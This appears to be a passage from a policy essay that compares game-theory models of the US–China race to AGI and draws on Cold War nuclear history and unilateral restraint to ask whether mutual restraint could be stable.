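*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses a model that can produce either game, although its title names only the prisoner's dilemma. Two equal countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c.

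Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, mutual restraint is stable as long as each country trusts the other. If the winner's prize is 1, the loser's is 0, and x is 0.18, as it is in Roussel and colleagues' model at parity, the threshold for c is about 0.32. If c stands for a 15% chance of a loss of size C, the threshold for C is about 2.1, not far from 1.6.

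The two models differ on what a state achieves by holding back alone. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the harm c as soon as either accelerates, no matter who wins. If one country races, the other can't reduce the danger by holding back, so it should race too, however much it fears a catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the winner's precautions, so a cautious state makes the world safer whenever it wins. That assumption seems right if the danger comes only from the first superintelligence. But RAND's c also covers great-power conflict and the misuse of AI to make weapons, and a winner's caution gives much less protection against those.

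Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each one. Countries earn something from ordinary AI progress while they wait. Restraint is stable if countries can punish cheating by accelerating permanently, AGI is far enough away, and mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual acceleration. The last condition could easily fail, since faster progress normally means better products to sell. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

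Katzke and Futerman reach the trust dilemma by accepting a premise of the argument for racing, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and asking what else would follow. A rival with nuclear weapons would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. Better secrecy wouldn't solve this, because a rival that couldn't keep up by stealing the work would have more reason to attack. The United States might avoid an attack if China thought it could win the race, but the race would then be too close to leave time for safety.

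The same premise makes loss of control more dangerous. A system that can defeat every army is the worst one to lose control of, and the sudden jump in capability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Roussel and colleagues' model treats W, C and the risk of a catastrophe as independent, but whatever pushes W towards 1 also raises the other two.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. But choosing these numbers assumes what the argument needs to show, that a state gains more from mutual restraint than from racing alone. Katzke and Futerman write that states would prefer not to build superintelligence if there is a "non-negligible"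 chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval. Yet in Roussel and colleagues' model, states at parity still face a prisoner's dilemma with a 15% chance of catastrophe when C is 1. For restraint to be the better choice, the danger has to be large relative to the prize, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two with a simple model. If neither side builds, nothing changes. If only one builds, it wins unless its AI causes "Doom", and if both build, each has an equal chance of being first. If Doom is D times as bad as winning is good, a side gains by building alone only when the probability of Doom is below 1/(1 + D). At that threshold, which is 10% if D is 9 and 1% if D is 99, the game becomes a trust dilemma.

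The cost of losing doesn't appear in this formula, because a state whose rival has stopped can't lose. Fear of defeat only affects how much assurance the state needs before it stops too. At a 15% risk, D has to be at least 5.7. Roussel and colleagues' minimum is much lower, at 1.6, partly because they measure from defeat while the post measures from the status quo. Measuring their catastrophe from mutual restraint instead raises the 1.6 to 4.2.

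| Model | What happens if both hold back | Where the danger comes from | When it is a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | One side still wins, safely | The winner's lack of precautions | At parity, when C is below a threshold |
| Abraham and colleagues | One side still wins, at no shared cost | Any acceleration by either side | When the gain from accelerating alone exceeds c |
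| Katzke and Futerman | Nobody builds superintelligence | War, loss of control, concentrated power | Never, if these dangers are grave enough |
| *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* | Nobody builds superintelligence | The winner's AI | When the probability of Doom is below 1/(1 + D) |

Two countries can still race for AGI when each expects a net loss, because each is more afraid of the other getting there first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this as a "suicide region". Roussel and colleagues' model has a similar region. In their model, once C is above about 2.8 at parity, each state would be better off with a safe defeat than a mutual race, but until C reaches 8.9, racing remains the best response to a rival that races.

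*Strategic Preemption* concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. This is a good objection in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, however, an agreement can help even if the payoffs stay the same, as long as each side has some way to check on the other.

### What the models leave out

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states move only once. Real governments can pause first and speed up later if their rival doesn't follow, which makes pausing less risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, competitors can change speed at any time. A leader may stop until the follower catches up, after which both advance no faster than safety research. The paper is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. The leader gives up its whole lead, so this kind of restraint is less attractive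 than pausing and still winning 62% of the time. The leader also stops only if safety research isn't too far behind. Otherwise it would lose too much growth while waiting, and the dangerous systems that already exist would remain dangerous during the pause.

Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing removes all risk. If a paused state still ran a 5% risk of catastrophe when it won, and lost just as much speed, the parity thresholds would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.7 and 13.8. The word "pause" is also misleading, because one of the two paused states goes on to build superintelligence. The model compares reckless development with very careful development. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a ban instead, and under a ban the leader wouldn't keep its 88% chance of winning. The model also doesn't let the loser carry on and build its own, possibly unsafe, system later.

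A state also contains people and companies whose interests can differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces an election every four years and may care more about the next one than about the country's long-term interest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that companies in a crowded market may race even at an expected loss, so a government that wanted to pause would also have to restrain its own industry. The people in charge may gain from things that harm their country. Katzke and Futerman count a coup by the project's controllers among the harms of racing, but the controllers might not see it as a harm. A reader of the LessWrong post commented that fast progress could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever.

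Finally, leaders act on what they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and in July 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the researchers' plain-language essay about the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

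The two governments may also disagree about C. Suppose at parity one thinks C is 1 and the other thinks it is 5. The first races whatever happens. The second would have paused if its rival had agreed with it, but 5 is below 8.9, so it races too. Because one sceptical government is enough to cause a race, the more worried government has a selfish reason to share its evidence of danger with its rival.

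## Did the nuclear races have to be run?

The United States made three of its biggest nuclear decisions because its leaders thought an enemy was about to overtake them, or already had. It built the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, the hydrogen bomb for fear of a Soviet one, and hundreds of long-range missiles partly because many Americans thought the Soviet Union had more. But Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb, but tested a true one three years after the Americans did. In 1961 it had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States.

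So American leaders overestimated their rival in all three cases. Whether they should have held back also depends on what they could have known at the time and how serious the consequences of a mistake would have been.

### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the best physicists in the world. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, therefore began with a reasonable fear of a German bomb. In *The Franck Report*, a June 1945 memorandum on the politics of the bomb, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory called Germany's work on such a weapon "the main motivation" for their own (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945).

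The German army had lost interest in a bomb in 1942, when it concluded that one would come too late to affect the war. The Allies didn't know this, so they sent the Alsos mission into Europe behind their armies. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on historical precedents, the mission was to capture German nuclear scientists, learn how far they had got, and keep their resources away from the Soviet Union. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers that a German physicist had left behind in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

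Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Once he knew that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave and went back to Britain. Hardly anyone else left. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. If Rotblat remembered this correctly, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival before Germany was out of the race.

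For about eight months, from Goudsmit's discovery to the first test in July 1945, the United States had no close competitor. Stopping would have meant giving up a weapon that might end the war with Japan sooner. It would also have given the Soviet Union, whose spies were already reporting on the project, a chance to build one first. But the Soviet effort was still small. An essay in The New York Review of Books dates Stalin's crash programme to the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Two weeks later, he set up a special committee under his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to run it. A pause in late 1944 would probably have lost the United States little of its lead over the Soviet Union, though it might have seriously hurt the war effort against Japan.

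News that the race with Germany was over also spread slowly. Franck and colleagues wrote that until the last day of the war in Europe, more than five months after Goudsmit's discovery, they had lived in "constant apprehension" of what the Germans might achieve. Secrecy apparently kept some of the project's own scientists from learning that the original reason for the project had gone.

### The Franck Report

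By June 1945 the question was whether to use the bomb on Japan. Franck and colleagues warned that, without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would start in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration".

They considered several ways the United States might stay safe in such a race, and rejected them all. Secrecy would help for a few years at most, because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts. A monopoly on uranium was unlikely, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had ore of its own. Building more bombs than everyone else wouldn't help much, because a rival that was falling behind might be tempted to strike first, and ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy the industry and most of the population in an area of 500 square miles.

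The Franck Report suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, and then offering to renounce it if other countries did the same. It argued that Soviet leaders would fear the destruction of Moscow and Leningrad as much as Americans feared for their own cities, and that only a lack of trust stood in the way of an agreement. In other words, it treated the nuclear race as a trust dilemma.

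Franck and colleagues also had an argument for people who thought an agreement was hopeless. If a race was inevitable, the country in front should want it to start as late as possible. The United States could have a substantial stockpile in five or six years, and other countries would hesitate to spend heavily while they weren't sure the bomb worked. Even a purely selfish government could accept this argument for restraint. Soviet spying weakened it, because Stalin already knew what the Americans were building, but he didn't hurry to build his own bomb until Hiroshima prompted him to.

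The report had little effect. The Interim Committee, a group of senior officials who handled atomic policy, took advice from four of the project's physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. They replied that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought military use might best serve the cause of peace if the United States told its allies first. On 21 June the committee decided to use the bomb without warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) recounts that neither group seriously considered the proposals for international control.

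Franck and colleagues predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

### The Baruch Plan

A year later the United States did propose an agreement. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines, and its inspectors could go anywhere. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating.

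The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, with all bombs banned and destroyed first and controls afterwards. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

The disagreement about which steps should come first was hard to resolve because one side was so far ahead. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement then broke down, American scientists would know how to build more and Soviet scientists wouldn't. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its advantage before it could check Soviet compliance. The Americans made agreement harder by testing two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during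 the talks.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how later researchers have interpreted this episode. Zaidi and Dafoe see 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

A fairer plan might have failed too. The political scientist Matthew Rendall studies how countries came to adopt and keep the bomb in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). In his online summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he writes that many scientists and politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. If so, Franck and colleagues were wrong that only mistrust stood in the way,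 because Stalin wanted his own bomb and reassurance alone was unlikely to change that.

### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, shocked most American officials. Some of them joined the physicist Edward Teller in urging a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse, and its designers can make it as powerful as they like by adding more of the cheap fusion fuel.

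The General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientists who advised the government's Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October with Oppenheimer as chair. Oppenheimer and some of the others apparently found all nuclear weapons repugnant, and they had worked for international control. But they accepted that, without a reliable agreement, the United States needed atomic bombs. The committee recommended producing more of them, including some for battlefield use, and supported tests of "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. It also thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But all eight members present opposed such an effort, because a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as the existing ones would be useful mainly for killing civilians.

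The members disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex that called for unilateral restraint, an unconditional commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. They hoped to set an example, and thought the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviets built the weapon anyway. Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex that condemned the hydrogen bomb even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge, and the main report describes their commitment as conditional on the Soviet response, so their proposal was closer to reciprocal restraint.

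Fermi and Rabi thought a pledge could work even without inspectors. The committee had explained that nobody could be confident in a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and other countries would probably detect a test that large. A government could do the theoretical work in secret, but it would have to risk being detected before it had a weapon it could trust.

The majority's commitment was less permanent than it sounded. They wrote in their annex that a hydrogen bomb "should never be produced", but then that mankind would be better off without one "until the present climate of world opinion changes". When asked about this at his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer answered that the committee had never meant unqualified and permanent opposition. But he admitted that the annex opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

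Truman rejected the committee's advice. On 31 January 1950 he told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, and six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme. Four days before the first order, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that his case definitely influenced the second order. It also reports that Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected the popular story that Fuchs had given away useful hydrogen bomb secrets. Nobody had a workable design until March 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one.

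The table lists the main tests. Its sources are *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a 1975 article by Herbert York, and *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, an essay about that article by the historian Wellerstein (2012). York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, developed his article into a book, *The Advisors*. A megaton is equivalent to a million tons of TNT.

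| Date | Country | Test | Yield in megatons | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 | First true hydrogen bomb, but it weighed over 50 tons |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 0.5 | Very large atomic bomb |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe-4 | 0.4 | Used some fusion, but the design couldn't reach the megaton range |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 | Hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft |
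| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | More than 1 | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, suitable for aircraft |

The Soviet Union tested its equivalent of Mike three years after the American test. Many people thought it had done so after only nine months, with Joe-4, which made Truman's decision look as if it had come just in time. But Joe-4 was less powerful than King, an atomic bomb that the Americans had tested the year before.

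### What would waiting have cost?

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored the American example and carried on, while the United States improved its atomic bombs. Joe-4 would then have caused alarm in August 1953, and the Americans would have started a crash programme of their own. With better computers and the results of the boosting tests, they would have had a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

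In York's "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so the two countries would have been roughly level. He thought it more likely that the Soviet test would have slipped to 1957 or 1958. Soviet scientists had learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. Without that test, the United States would probably have been first even if it had waited more than three years. In 1952 a State Department panel under Oppenheimer had urged the government not to carry out the test.

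Wellerstein agrees that the United States was in little danger. In 1955 it had 3,057 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 200, as well as long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory. But he points to a weakness in York's timeline. Teller and Ulam found their design while working in the crash programme, and nobody knows how long the idea would have taken without the programme. He adds that historians still disagree about how and when the Soviets found theirs.

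The strongest evidence about Soviet intentions comes from Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident. In his memoirs, quoted in an EncycloSearch entry, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as a clever trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* notes that these leaders needed no persuading to build the bomb. Sakharov described his position in those years as "practically a mirror image" of Edward Teller's.

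Other evidence supports Sakharov. In October 1945, five days after the London Times reported that a "superbomb" was possible, Beria ordered a physicist to ask Niels Bohr about it. According to Physics Today (1996), Soviet planners decided in 1950 that a powerful atomic bomb couldn't replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because they wanted to show that they could harness fusion. Sakharov was a young physicist at the time and didn't sit in on Stalin's decisions, but nothing in this record suggests that Stalin was waiting for an American example.

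Sakharov's judgement is a serious problem for the majority's hope of leading by example. It weakens York's argument much less, because York also assumed that the Soviets wouldn't reciprocate and claimed that waiting would have done little harm even so.

The trust dilemma clarifies how the two claims are related. In the earlier table of payoffs, a mutual race is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. York thought that holding back alone would have been almost as good for the United States as a mutual race. If it is worth 0.9, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival will also hold back is above 9%, rather than 50%. If Stalin was very unlikely to reciprocate, as Sakharov's account suggests, racing was still better, but only slightly. And if American leaders preferred an American monopoly on hydrogen bombs to a world without them, they were in a prisoner's dilemma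 and would have raced whatever they expected Stalin to do.

York's case for waiting depended partly on a change of leaders. Stalin died in March 1953, and York thought Eisenhower and Khrushchev were more interested in arms limits than their predecessors. He put the chance that they would have stopped the hydrogen bomb at much less than even, but thought the potential benefit was large enough to justify a small risk. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, also thought the two countries may have missed a great opportunity. Writing in The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

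Waiting would have been harder than it looks on York's timeline. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, less than five months after Truman's first order. A president who had just renounced the hydrogen bomb would have come under enormous pressure to change his mind.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles about a year after it deployed its first few, and 500 within two or three years. In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in that year's presidential election.

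The analysts had few pictures of missile sites, so they relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce. Khrushchev encouraged the high estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. American U-2 spy planes found no sign of large deployments, but they had photographed only part of the country when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960 and the flights stopped. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap and resisted calls for a crash programme, but he couldn't defend himself in public without revealing secret intelligence.

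Satellites soon provided better evidence. In September 1961 the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably no more than six. The United States had several times as many missiles and well over a thousand bombers.

Waiting for the satellites would therefore have carried very little risk. They had begun returning photographs in August 1960, and the bombers could deter an attack in the meantime. But Kennedy expanded the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes in March 1961, six months before the agencies lowered their estimate, and he didn't undo the expansion afterwards. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The American lead was also one of Khrushchev's likely reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962.

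The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates. Even in September 1961, its intelligence chief thought the Soviets had about 50 launchers. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying over Chinese AI with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The missile gap fits that description well, although Khrushchev also exaggerated the threat.

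### Can hindsight judge these decisions?

A government can be right to act on a fear that turns out to be false. In 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been about the worst possible result of losing the race. The decision to build the atomic bomb looks reasonable, even though Germany wasn't close to having one. The failure to reconsider that decision in late 1944 is harder to defend, because by then there was evidence that Germany wasn't close, and Rotblat reached his conclusion at the time.

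Unlike Truman, York knew which designs had worked and that no nuclear war had followed, because he was writing 25 years later. But the committee had already made his main argument in October 1949, when it wrote that atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack. The committee underestimated Soviet progress. It thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would succeed within a decade, and they took six years. That mistake doesn't weaken the argument about retaliation, which doesn't depend on when the Soviets succeeded.

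These cases don't prove that rivals are always further behind than they seem. The first Soviet atomic bomb came sooner than most officials had expected. York writes that scientists had estimated at the end of the war that it would take four or five years, but that many officials had forgotten this or never heard it, and thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

Better information also came too late to change much. Rendall explains part of this with the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to change while people still disagree about its dangers, and by the time they agree, institutions and habits have grown up around it. In his view, people alive today get most of the benefit of nuclear weapons, while other countries and future generations bear most of the expected harm. York's calculation covers only what the United States would have lost by waiting in the 1950s,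 so it leaves out the risk of nuclear war that every later generation has inherited. How much that matters depends partly on whether the weapons have prevented other wars. Sakharov, looking back after more than forty years, thought the balance of terror might have helped prevent a third world war, but he was "not at all sure of this".

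## What happened when a state held back first?

York could only estimate what would have happened if the United States had delayed the hydrogen bomb, because Truman went ahead. On other occasions during the Cold War, one superpower did stop first. The other's response ranged from a matching cut within days to a secret twenty-year build-up.

### The first test moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to stop too. It had just finished its biggest series of tests so far, so it gave up little at first. The United States went ahead with a large series it was about to begin in the Pacific. But the announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The three governments agreed to a conference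 of scientists on whether secret tests could be detected. The scientists reported in August that a detection system was feasible, and Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a treaty began.

Both sides then tested as much as they could before the talks. The Soviet Union started again in the autumn, the United States finished a series in Nevada on 30 October, and the last Soviet tests took place on 1 and 3 November. After that, none of the three countries tested for almost three years.

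Time reported in 1959 that the halt seriously hindered American research on compact weapons with less fallout. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission objected, but Eisenhower overruled them and extended the halt to the end of the year. He then let the formal promise lapse. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he said that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce it first, and that its weapons laboratories would keep working in the meantime.

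The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. On 30 October it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. Soviet engineers must have needed months to prepare so many tests, so they were probably at work while diplomats in Geneva were still discussing a ban. Khrushchev's likely motives were the crisis over Berlin and the American lead in missiles.

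Kennedy ordered underground tests four days later, and the first took place within two weeks. But the United States wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere, and didn't do so until April 1962. It was well ahead in missiles, so losing a few months did little military damage. The Soviet Union hadn't broken a treaty, but the episode still convinced many American officials that a moratorium without inspection was a trap.

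### Osgood's theory and the 1963 test ban

A few weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, the psychologist Charles Osgood told a student peace group at Harvard that he saw some hope in the arms race itself, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961). The two sides answered each hostile move with another, which meant they were watching and copying each other closely, and he thought they might copy friendly moves too. Earlier that year, for example, the Soviet Union had released the crew of an American spy plane, and Kennedy had confirmed that U-2 flights over Soviet territory had ended.

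Osgood called his method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state announces a small conciliatory step in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy, and invites its rival to respond in its own way. The state takes the step whether or not the rival promises anything in return, and keeps taking such steps for a considerable time even if the first ones go unanswered. If the rival responds, the next step can be bigger. Throughout, the state keeps enough weapons to retaliate, so it can survive being wrong about its rival. In a trust dilemma, GRIT can raise each side's confidence in the other without risking much on any one step.

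In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and promised that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Soviet stations stopped jamming the Voice of America. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* reports that the two superpowers also made reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, in troops in Central Europe and in the production of bomb material.

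The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the months between the speech and Kennedy's death as an experiment, and thought the results largely supported Osgood's theory. In his view, the steps slowed that autumn because public hopes had risen faster than the administration wanted, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was coming, not because they had failed. According to the Belfer Center essay, Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson.

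But it is hard to tell from the events of 1963 how much one state's restraint influenced the other. Kennedy announced in the same speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to talks in Moscow, so the speech can't have caused that decision. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him reason to want calmer relations with the West.

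Both countries also gave up little under the treaty. The United States had finished a large atmospheric series in 1962, and underground tests remained legal. The National Security Archive has published the arguments of Air Force advisers, who wanted those tests to check the stockpile and design new weapons. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty ended most of the fallout but did little to slow weapons development. It didn't need inspectors because other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away.

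### Gorbachev stops alone

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The Reagan administration refused, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times. That December he offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined, according to Time. In a statement a year later, the Soviet Union counted 24 American tests since the halt began and warned that its restraint couldn't last indefinitely, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after another American test.

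*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives several reasons for the American refusal. The United States was halfway through modernising its nuclear forces, while Soviet modernisation was slowing down. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and wanted to stop the Americans from catching up. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. They were at least partly right, because the Soviets noted in a paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit that limits on testing could hold back American beam weapons. Reagan's officials also remembered 1961, and the diplomat Jack Matlock wrote that they were determined "never to be taken in again".

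The way Gorbachev announced the halt didn't help. He wrote to Reagan privately but went on television the next day, which American officials took as a sign that he didn't expect an agreement. They had meanwhile rushed out their own public offer, an invitation to watch a test in Nevada, which the Soviet news agency dismissed as a distraction. When Gorbachev extended the halt in August 1986, FBIS (1986), which monitored foreign broadcasts for the American government, judged that he was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in the West.

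A halt is unlikely to persuade a rival when the state gives up little by stopping. Suppose Reagan's advisers had seen a 30% chance that Gorbachev was sincere. A sincere leader would announce a halt 90% of the time, and an insincere one 60% of the time, because his tests were finished anyway. The announcement should then have raised their estimate only to 39%. If stopping had meant giving up so much that an insincere leader would do it just 10% of the time, the estimate should have risen to 79%. These numbers are invented, but they fit Yoder and Haynes's point that a hostile state will also cooperate when the stakes are trivial.

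The halt became harder to maintain as it continued through more than 20 American tests. The political scientist Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill quote, thinks this persistence did begin to weaken Western distrust. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground tests. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the talks that led to these steps. How much it helped is hard to say, because the Reagan administration had wanted to verify the old treaties all along.

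### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. It would also remove all tactical nuclear weapons, about 500, from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He took the strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several new missiles. He was willing to do all this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited it to take similar steps.

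Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships. He also took bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert, and stopped nuclear tests for a year. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, announced further cuts in January 1992. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest cut in so short a time, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018).

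Bush gave up weapons that his forces barely needed any more. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* explained that modern conventional explosives could do nearly everything short-range nuclear weapons were designed for. He mainly worried that the Soviet Union would lose control of its own weapons. In August, a group of Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power, and thousands of nuclear shells were spread across a country that was breaking up.

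Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus was also a paramount concern for Moscow. Gorbachev had urged many of these measures for years. Some of his officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, but they had a financial reason to agree. Bidgood and Revill report that a Soviet analyst estimated the cuts would save 11 billion roubles, or about $263 million at the time.

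Both sides moved quickly by forgoing inspections of each other's withdrawals. Western estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, so nobody outside the Soviet Union could tell how many warheads had been withdrawn. No treaty has ever limited these weapons. Gorbachev's one-year test halt had a more lasting result. It prompted Congress to pass a moratorium on American tests in 1992, and the United States has kept to it ever since.

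### Nixon renounces biological weapons

The United States spent 25 years learning to use diseases as weapons. By 1969 the Army had tested them extensively on land and at sea, and calculated that it could mount a large-scale attack. The programme "had finally reached fruition" when President Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all biological weapons and limited future work to defences such as vaccines. He added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

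Nixon's advisers thought the United States could give up biological weapons because it had better ones. The President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that germs acted slowly, behaved unpredictably, spoiled in storage and had little use on a battlefield. They also added little to deterrence, because the country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The National Security Council agreed, but decided to keep chemical weapons.

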